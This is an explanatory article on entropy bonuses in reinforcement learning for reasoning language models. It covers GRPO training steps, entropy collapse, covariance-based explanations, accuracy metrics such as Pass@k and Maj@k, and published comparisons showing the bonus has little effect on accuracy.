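# Entropy bonuses and accuracy in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

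## What is an entropy bonus, and how are reasoning models trained?

An entropy bonus is a term in a training objective that grows when a learning system spreads its probability more evenly over its available choices. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes its parameters to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Such programs tend to settle early on whatever worked first, and the bonus is meant to counter this. Adding this term is also called entropy regularisation.

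Researchers developed the entropy bonus on small test problems and later used it widely for video games and simulated robots. Reasoning models are a newer application. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. Reinforcement learning makes these models more accurate at mathematics and programming, but the entropy bonus has so far helped them less than its results in other applications would suggest.

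A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy, and it also determines the probability of each full response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token. Together these fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the new token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. A video game can produce a new situation even when the player repeats the same action, but a language model that always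 answers a prompt the same way will never try a different response.

### One training step

Most training of reasoning models uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it through a verifier, a program that looks at the response and returns $r = 1$ if the final answer is exactly correct and $r = 0$ otherwise. For code, the verifier runs unit tests. Training tries to maximise the expected reward

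$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r\,],$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is simply the average accuracy on the training prompts.

The usual way to climb this objective is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or one of its many variants. A step begins with a question $q$, for which the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; eight will do for an example. Suppose the verifier accepts two of the eight. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, which expresses how much better or worse it scored than the group:

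$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so training reinforces a false start in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem.

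A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. If only one response in eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65; if seven were, each would have 0.38. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no response differs from the average, so the question contributes nothing to the reward signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the all-wrong case is a problem because the questions that most need a new line of reasoning have no correct response to reinforce.

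GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the expected reward. For language models that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. Replacing it with a group average saves a great deal of memory, and Yang and colleagues give this as one reason why GRPO and similar methods became the default. (The original GRPO experiments scored responses with a learned reward model. RLVR puts an automatic check in its place and leaves the rest alone.)

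With the advantages in hand, the trainer changes the parameters. For each token the algorithm tracks the ratio between its probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that wrote the response:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}.$$

Only the numerator changes as the trainer adjusts $\theta$. The objective multiplies ratio by advantage, with a cap, so that each token contributes

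$$\ell_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in the group. The trainer adjusts $\theta$ to increase the result.

The cap, known as clipping, comes from PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a token had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it, the objective improves until that probability rises to 0.36 for a correct response, or falls to 0.24 for a wrong one, and then goes flat. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the penalty in place so that the update can still correct it. On seven simulated-robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best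 run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

According to the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive to change the ratio, but not the ratio itself, so updates made for other tokens can still move a probability past the boundary. Clipping also matters only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of responses. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so every ratio was exactly one when that update was computed, and clipping had no effect.

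The last term in the objective is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Here it compares the policy with a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it token by token as

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

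The penalty on a token is zero if its probability has not changed and about 0.19 if its probability has doubled, multiplied by the coefficient $\beta$ (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). It discourages the policy from drifting away from fluent text as it is trained to increase reward. Some training recipes leave the penalty out.

### Measuring entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the next token at position $t$ it is

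$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the policy's probability for token $v$, given the question and the text so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their contributions are 0.095, 0.217 and 0.046, which add up to about 0.36 nats. If all three had probability one third, the entropy would be $\log 3$, or about 1.10 nats, the highest value three options allow. Exponentiating turns nats into something easier to picture, an effective number of choices: 1.4 for the lopsided distribution and 3 for the even one. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens the maximum is about 11.9 nats.

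This quantity is the token entropy, and papers usually report its average over the positions in a response. Sequence entropy is the spread of the distribution over whole responses. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, writes it as

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

with $a_t$ the token drawn at step $t$ and $s_t$ the text before it. It equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response. The difference matters as soon as responses change length. A policy that averages 0.36 nats per token has a sequence entropy of about 36 nats if it writes 100 tokens and about 360 if it writes 1,000, although it is no less certain about any single word. "Entropy" in a paper on reasoning models most often means the token average, and an early fall of that average towards zero, after which sampled responses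 are nearly alike, goes by the name of entropy collapse.

### Adding the bonus

GRPO as first published has no entropy term; experimenters add one. In the plain form given by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, the new objective is

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} H_t,$$

where $J_{\text{PO}}$ is whatever policy objective was there before, such as GRPO's, and $\lambda$ is the entropy coefficient. Shen uses the sum over the response in place of the average, which means that a longer response can collect a larger bonus.

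The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much entropy counts relative to accuracy. If the whole response is a single token and the objective is accuracy plus $\lambda$ times entropy, one extra nat counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy at $\lambda = 0.01$ and ten points at $\lambda = 0.1$. If the token at 0.90 in the earlier three-token distribution is the correct answer, making the distribution uniform would add 0.74 nats, equivalent to 0.7 or 7 points of accuracy at those two values. It would also lower accuracy by 57 points, so the objective would fall in both cases. A coefficient near zero changes almost nothing, while Jiang and colleagues found that too large a value flattens a reasoning model's token probabilities until the text stops making sense.

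The entropy bonus does not depend on the verifier. It increases whenever probability is spread more evenly over tokens, whether those tokens are promising or useless, and it is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The KL divergence from the policy to the uniform distribution equals $\log|\mathcal{V}| - H_t$, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with the uniform distribution as the reference model. Both the entropy bonus and the ordinary KL penalty discourage the policy from putting all its probability on one response, but the ordinary KL penalty pulls the policy back towards a model that already writes sensible text.

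### Where the bonus came from

Researchers were maximising entropy in reinforcement learning well before anyone applied the idea to reasoning models. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) used simple reinforcement learning methods to search for the highest points of mathematical functions. One variant, which also maximised entropy, did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure.

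The entropy bonus entered deep reinforcement learning through A3C, a method that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) added the policy's entropy to the objective and reported that this improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on a poor deterministic policy. They gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 for Atari video games and a car-racing simulator, and 0.0001 for controlling simulated bodies. A year later, Schulman and colleagues included the bonus as an option in PPO. They also used a weight of 0.01 on Atari, but trained their simulated robots without the bonus.

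Soft actor-critic went furthest. In A3C and PPO the bonus is a side term, computed separately at each state. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, made entropy part of what the agent is trying to accumulate:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,\big].$$

Here $\alpha$, the temperature, plays the same role as $\lambda$. Because future entropy now counts as reward, the agent also benefits from reaching situations where several actions remain worth trying. On a simulated humanoid, Haarnoja and colleagues compared five runs of the full method with five runs of a deterministic version that did not maximise entropy. Performance varied widely across random starting points for the deterministic version, and much less for the full method.

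In these fields, an entropy bonus makes a walking robot try other movements when it would otherwise keep refining a clumsy gait. When several movements work about equally well, the bonus keeps the robot using all of them. The balance between the bonus and the reward still needed tuning. When rewards were small relative to the entropy term, soft actor-critic's policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit what it had learned, and when they were large, it became nearly deterministic and got stuck. The randomness helped during training, but for the final evaluation Haarnoja and colleagues switched it off and used the mean action, which generally scored higher.

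Yang and colleagues call the role of entropy regularisation "less clear" for language models, noting that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without an explicit bonus.

### Measuring accuracy

Whether a bonus helps depends partly on which accuracy metric is used. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is correct. Estimating it from one sample per question is noisy, especially on a short test such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the year's two exams have 30 questions in total and one lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Researchers therefore often sample $k$ responses per question and report the average accuracy, Avg@k, which is a less noisy estimate of Pass@1.

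Maj@k measures how often the most common final answer among $k$ responses is correct. It can be far higher than the average accuracy of those responses, because a correct answer that appears in only a modest share of them can still be the most common if the wrong answers are scattered. On the 2024 AIME, Jiang and colleagues measured an Avg@32 of 11.0% and a Maj@32 of 30.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, before any reinforcement learning.

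Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. The obvious way to estimate it, plugging the measured Pass@1 into $1 - (1 - p)^k$, gives values that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. That paper's remedy is to draw $n \geq k$ responses, count the number $c$ that are correct, and compute

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

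which is the fraction of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain at least one success. With 2 correct out of 10 and $k = 5$, this gives 0.78, where the shortcut gives 0.67.

Pass@1 and Pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test of two problems, a model might solve problem A in half of its attempts and problem B in a tenth of them before training. After training, it solves A in 95% of its attempts and never solves B. In this example, the wrong answers to A are scattered, while the wrong answers to B are mostly the same.

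| | Solves A | Solves B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Maj@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 30% | 83% | about 50% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is better for someone who wants one good answer, but worse for someone who can check ten answers, or who wants to continue training and needs occasional successes on B to learn from.

Real models show the same pattern. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR and found that the trained versions did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9% at $k = 128$. A model could guess some answers correctly in that many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions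 in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model answered 25 of these questions correctly, and for 24 of them, at least one response had valid reasoning.

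## Why does entropy fall during training?

Entropy falls quickly early in training when nothing counteracts it. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, token entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

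Part of this fall is unavoidable because a more accurate model puts less probability on wrong responses, which usually far outnumber right ones. The rest comes from how training divides probability among the correct responses, which does not affect accuracy.

### The fall that accuracy requires

Suppose a prompt has $K$ correct responses and $M$ wrong ones, and the policy is correct with probability $C$. The most spread-out policy with that accuracy divides $C$ evenly among the correct responses and $1-C$ evenly among the wrong ones. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to bound the entropy:

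$$H \le H_b(C) + C\log K + (1-C)\log M,$$

where $H_b(C) = -C\log C - (1-C)\log(1-C)$. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the response will be right. The other two are the uncertainty about which right or wrong response it will be.

With 1,000 possible responses, a policy that picks at random has an entropy of 6.9 nats. The table gives the highest possible entropy at higher accuracies.

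| Accuracy | 1 correct response | 10 correct | 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 nats | 5.3 nats | 6.4 nats |
| 90% | 1.0 nats | 3.1 nats | 5.1 nats |
| 100% | 0 nats | 2.3 nats | 4.6 nats |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers the maximum entropy by 3.1 nats if there is one correct response and by 2.2 nats if there are ten. Jiang, Han and colleagues conclude that a model should find many different correct solutions, because the maximum then falls more slowly. But the effect is only logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in the number of correct responses reduces the drop between 50% and 90% accuracy by a little over 0.9 nats.

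The bound is an upper limit, and a policy's entropy can be far below it. A policy that splits its probability evenly between one correct response and one wrong one is 50% accurate and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. It could reach 90% accuracy and raise its entropy to 3.1 nats by spreading 90% of its probability evenly over all ten correct responses and the other 10% evenly over all 990 wrong ones.

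The ceiling on entropy is also high for real problems, because every wording counts as a separate response. If a written solution has 50 places where two phrasings are equally good, it has $2^{50}$ correct versions. A policy that used them all equally often would have about 35 nats of sequence entropy at 100% accuracy. Perfect accuracy therefore forces entropy to zero only if there is exactly one acceptable text.

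### Collapse among the correct responses

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, explain why training loses entropy that it could have kept. For a single prompt, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses. A policy that always writes the same correct solution gets the maximum reward of 1, as does one that spreads its probability evenly over all correct solutions. Many policies earn this same reward, and the reward does not favor the most diverse one, although Jiang, Han and colleagues describe that policy as the end point of training.

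Sampling then pushes the model towards the approaches it already uses most. Suppose a problem has two correct approaches, which the model currently uses 40% and 10% of the time. (Lochab and colleagues treat all responses that share a strategy as one solution.) In a group of eight responses, the first approach appears 3.2 times on average and the second 0.8 times. GRPO gives every correct response the same advantage, so the first approach gets four times as much reinforcement.

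To see how this compounds, it helps to know how a language model produces probabilities. For each option it computes a number $z$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}.$$

The log of the ratio between two probabilities is therefore the difference between their logits. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, Lochab and colleagues derive its expected change in one step:

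$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K\,\big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the effective learning rate, $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct response, and $K$ is now the number of responses sampled. If $\eta A^+$ is 0.1 in the example, the ratio rises from 4.0 to 5.1 in one step. The gap is then wider, so the next step widens it faster.

Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which one draws coloured balls and adds more of whichever colours came up. GRPO's feedback is stronger because, in the formula above, the more likely solution gains share on average, whereas in the standard urn each colour's expected share stays constant and only chance changes its actual share.

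Eventually the rarer solution stops appearing in the samples. With eight responses per prompt, a solution with probability 1% appears in about 8% of groups, and one with probability 0.1% appears in fewer than 1%. A correct solution that isn't sampled gets no reinforcement, and its probability shrinks as those of the sampled correct solutions grow. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible.

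They tested the argument on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, where they could read off every probability exactly. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from each of three starting points, with five random seeds each:

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Winner in five runs | Final entropy among correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | the likeliest, 5 times | about 16% of the maximum |
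| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | the likeliest, 5 times | about 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | first output 3 times, the others once each | collapsed in every run |

In the first two rows, the policy ended with the equivalent of about 1.2 and 1.4 equally likely solutions out of three. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high throughout, so a plot of accuracy would not have shown this loss of diversity. The last row matters most because its three outputs began equally likely. Chance made the first samples uneven, and training amplified whichever output was ahead.

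The toy shows that the mechanism works, but not how much of the collapse in a language model it accounts for. Each toy output has its own logit, so an output that is never sampled gets no help from the others. In a neural network all responses share parameters, and reinforcing one solution can also raise the probability of a similar one that nobody sampled. The push also weakens as accuracy rises, since a correct response has little advantage in a group that is mostly correct. That may be why the toy policies stopped short of complete collapse. (Lochab and colleagues go on to propose a training method, UCPO, that favours the underrepresented correct solutions.)

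### Covariance between probability and advantage

These arguments concern whole responses and where training ends up. A second line of work asks what one update does to entropy, and the algebra is short. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives a compact version. If an update changes each probability $\pi(a)$ by a small amount $d\pi(a)$, then

$$dH = -\sum_a d\pi(a)\,\big(1 + \log\pi(a)\big) = -\sum_a d\pi(a)\log\pi(a).$$

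The 1 drops out because the probabilities still add up to one, so their changes add up to zero. Next, $d\pi(a)$ equals $\pi(a)\,d\log\pi(a)$, which turns the sum into an average under the policy. Since $d\log\pi(a)$ averages to zero under the policy, the average of the product is a covariance:

$$dH = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ d\log\pi(a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when an update shifts probability toward options that were already likely. This holds for any small update to any policy, regardless of the reward.

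Cui and colleagues, who adapted an earlier proof by Liu, connect the formula to the advantage. A change in log-probability is a change in the logit minus a constant that is the same for every option, and constants do not affect a covariance. So one can replace $d\log\pi(a)$ with the change in the logit, $\Delta z_a$. If each option has its own independent logit, the policy gradient, which is the basic method underlying GRPO, changes it by $\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$. This gives

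$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big).$$

The three tokens in the earlier example have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which give an entropy of 0.36 nats. If only the most likely token is correct, the average reward is 0.9 and the advantages (without GRPO's division by the standard deviation) are +0.1, −0.9 and −0.9. The covariance is positive, and a step with $\eta = 1$ lowers the entropy to about 0.32. If only the second token is correct, the advantages are −0.09, +0.91 and −0.09, the covariance is negative, and the same step raises the entropy to about 0.39.

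Entropy falls when the responses a model is most likely to give tend to be right, because reinforcement then makes them even more likely. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is normal early in training, because a pretrained model's confidence is fairly well calibrated, so its more likely responses are better on average.

In a related method, the natural policy gradient, the change in the logit is proportional to $A(a)$ alone, and the covariance is between $\log\pi(a)$ and $A(a)$. Two correct responses with the same advantage would then gain equally, so their probability ratio would not drift on average. The compounding that Lochab and colleagues describe therefore depends on the ordinary policy gradient, in which more likely options get larger updates.

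To test the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making one update per batch and treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance was large and positive at first, then settled at a lower positive level, and the rate at which entropy fell changed in a similar way. The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, which fits the calibration explanation because the model's most probable response is less reliably correct on hard prompts.

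Two curves that both start high and then decay will look alike even if they are only loosely related. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps on independent logits, whereas language models are normally trained with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter. The first covariance formula doesn't depend on the choice of optimiser, but replacing the actual changes in the logits with advantages is harder to justify.

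Interventions give the covariance account better support. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and many variants of it. One variant, Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov, cancels the updates for a small share of high-covariance tokens. Entropy ended at 0.21 nats with Clip-Cov, compared with 0.02 under ordinary GRPO and 0.06 when the same share of tokens was cancelled at random among those with positive advantages. High-covariance tokens evidently have a disproportionate effect on entropy, even if the formula is only an approximation.

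The covariance can also change sign. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* describes a case in which penalties on wrong responses are strong enough to lower the probability of every sampled response, including the correct ones. This can happen because the responses share parameters. If their gradients point in similar directions, pushing down the probability of wrong responses strongly also pushes down that of correct ones. If the most likely responses lose the most probability, entropy rises.

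### Tokens that raise entropy and tokens that lower it

At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues measured a mean covariance of only 0.003 per token. The mean was 0.152 for the top half of tokens, which implies about −0.146 for the bottom half. The net fall in entropy is therefore a small difference between two large and opposite effects. It is also very unevenly distributed across tokens, since the top 0.02% had a mean covariance of 5.654 and contributed about 0.0011 of the 0.003.

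Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, track these two effects through training. They estimate the change in entropy at position $t$ as

$$\Delta H_t = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[A_t\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big)^2\,\big(\log\pi(a) + H_t\big)\Big],$$

and apply it to each token that the model generated. The last bracket is positive if the token's probability is above $e^{-H_t}$ and negative if it is below. In the three-token example $e^{-0.36}$ is 0.70, so the token at 0.90 counts as likely and the other two as rare. Together with the sign of the advantage, this decides the direction:

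| | Token above $e^{-H_t}$ | Token below $e^{-H_t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | lowers entropy | raises entropy |
| Negative advantage | raises entropy | lowers entropy |

The formula of Cui and colleagues weights the tokens differently but gives the same signs.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added up the tokens' estimated effects on entropy at each step. The entropy-lowering tokens far outweighed the entropy-raising ones during the first 50 steps, when entropy dropped from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero. After that, the net change was close to zero. Their correction, OPEFO, strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two estimated effects balance.

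The imbalance arises mainly because models sample likely tokens most often, so most tokens in a correct response are ones the policy already favoured. Jin and colleagues tested this by training on one sign of advantage at a time. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats with only non-negative advantages and at 0.88 nats with only non-positive ones. In the second case, the penalties fell mostly on likely tokens and moved probability to the alternatives. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 42.3% and 42.7% respectively, against 45.0% for ordinary GRPO, so high entropy alone did not produce a better model.

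Clipping adds to the imbalance. With the usual setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token above 0.83 can never reach it because its limit would be above 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens in correct responses, which are the ones that raise entropy. Xu and colleagues confirmed that tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to raise entropy, while those clipped at the lower limit tended to lower it. When Jin and colleagues loosened only the upper limit, raising its $\epsilon$ to 0.28, entropy ended at 0.54 nats instead of 0.018. When they loosened only the lower limit, it ended at 0.016.

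But clipping is not the root cause. Xu and colleagues also ran GRPO with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect, and entropy collapsed in much the same way. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell less with one update per batch, ending at 0.12 nats, than with four, where it ended at 0.018. The two results may differ because Xu and colleagues used a learning rate almost three times as high for their single-update training.

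How far entropy falls also depends on the training data. When Jin and colleagues cut their training set from about 17,000 problems to 616, chosen from a few clusters of similar prompts, final entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.024 nats. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was slightly higher with the smaller set, at 45.1% against 44.1%.

### Does accuracy have to be paid for with entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve describes how accuracy and entropy move together in their runs:

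$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is accuracy on validation problems, $H$ is the average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and training set. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices per token, the curve says that accuracy rises in a straight line as that number shrinks towards one. At zero entropy it reaches $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. A model at 0.5 nats still has $0.65a$ to gain before it gets there, and a model at 0.1 nats only $0.11a$.

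The curve fitted all 11 models, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families, on both mathematics and code. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and within the Qwen2.5 family the curve's two constants changed smoothly with model size.

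Cui and colleagues conclude from this fit that a model gains accuracy by using up entropy, and stops improving when none is left. The fit alone cannot establish that. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a two-parameter curve could link them even if neither limited the other. Cui and colleagues also doubt that the relationship is universal, because researchers who used other models, or trained on responses from outside the policy, saw different patterns. Their own methods for controlling entropy depart from the curve too. One of them, KL-Cov, kept entropy more than ten times as high as the baseline's plateau and still scored better than the baseline.

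Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy (Avg@64) for models trained only on mathematics. If lower entropy always came with higher accuracy, the correlation would be −1 on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation with entropy |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 |
| AIME 2025 | +0.05 |
| MATH500 | +0.09 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 |
| Minerva | −0.15 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 |
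| IF-Eval (following instructions) | +0.63 |

Only the coding benchmark shows the expected pattern, and the models had no coding problems in their training data.

Jin and colleagues also tried to hold entropy near its starting level of 0.37 nats by adding an entropy bonus whenever it fell below that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended at 34.0% with entropy at 0.31 nats, compared with 31.4% and 0.018 nats for ordinary GRPO. A gap of 2.6 points on 30 questions is weak evidence that the extra entropy helped. But if the same curve related accuracy to entropy in both runs, the high-entropy model would have scored $0.34a$ lower than the other, and it scored higher.

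## Does an entropy bonus lower benchmark accuracy?

In most published comparisons, a plain entropy bonus has little effect on the accuracy of reasoning models. Researchers ran the same training with and without the bonus in eleven cases, and single-sample accuracy was higher with the bonus in seven and lower in four. Nine of the changes were smaller than one percentage point, and the largest was a fall of 2.7 points.

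The eleven cases come from four papers. Lochab and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and Shen each tested three models, and Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, tested two. All of them trained on mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, and the others used GRPO itself. Each paper proposes another way to preserve exploration and includes the plain bonus as one of the baselines.

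| Comparison | Coefficient | Benchmarks | One sample (%), without → with | Several samples (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lochab and colleagues, distilled 1.5B | 0.001 | 5 | 41.75 → 41.61 | Pass@64: 74.81 → 74.97 |
| Lochab and colleagues, distilled 7B | – | 5 | 47.38 → 48.00 | Pass@64: 79.69 → 81.74 |
| Lochab and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 5 | 34.05 → 31.36 | Pass@64: 68.37 → 69.01 |
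| Fu and colleagues, distilled 1.5B | 0.001 | 6 | 48.4 → 48.7 | Pass@32: 70.1 → 69.5 |
| Fu and colleagues, distilled 7B | 0.001 | 6 | 58.9 → 59.2 | Pass@32: 77.2 → 76.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.001 | 5 | 44.2 → 44.5 | Maj@k: 48.7 → 49.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | – | 5 | 36.3 → 35.2 | Maj@k: 42.3 → 42.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | – | 5 | 7.3 → 6.6 | Maj@k: 7.7 → 7.6 |
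| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.002 | 6 | 44.95 → 45.22 | – |
| Shen, distilled 1.5B | – | 6 | 61.62 → 62.52 | – |
| Shen, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.002 | 6 | 51.35 → 51.50 | – |

The one-sample column is Pass@1 or Avg@k, averaged over the benchmarks. A dash marks a coefficient or metric that the paper does not report for that model. The distilled models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate responses from DeepSeek-R1, so they write long chains of reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

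The table is mainly useful for comparing scores within a row, because the papers use different benchmarks and response length limits. For example, after ordinary GRPO training, the distilled 1.5B model scored 19.1% on AIME 2024 in Lochab and colleagues' tests and 33.2% in Fu and colleagues'. Much of this gap is probably because Lochab's group capped responses at 3,072 tokens, while Fu's group trained with a cap of 8,192.

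The median change in single-sample accuracy is a gain of about 0.3 points, but the mean is a loss of about 0.2 because the one large fall outweighs several small gains. Seven rises out of eleven is also weak evidence of a benefit, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in eleven tosses about 27% of the time.

### Which changes are larger than the noise?

Two runs of the same training rarely reach the same accuracy, because the model samples its responses at random and so different ones are reinforced. Only Fu and colleagues measured this variation. They trained with GRPO from three random seeds, and the six-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for the 1.5B model and 0.44 for the 7B model. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.64 points, so two runs with identical set-ups would often differ by half a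 point and occasionally by 1.3. The gain that Fu and colleagues found from the bonus, 0.3 points at both sizes, is well within that range.

By this standard, only the fall on Qwen2.5-7B stands out, and the loss of 1.1 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is borderline. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Pooling the two model sizes gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.3 points for the true standard deviation, and at 1.3 even a gap of 2.7 points between two runs would be unremarkable. Shen's comparisons are probably noisier, because they use four responses per question, whereas Fu and colleagues used 32.

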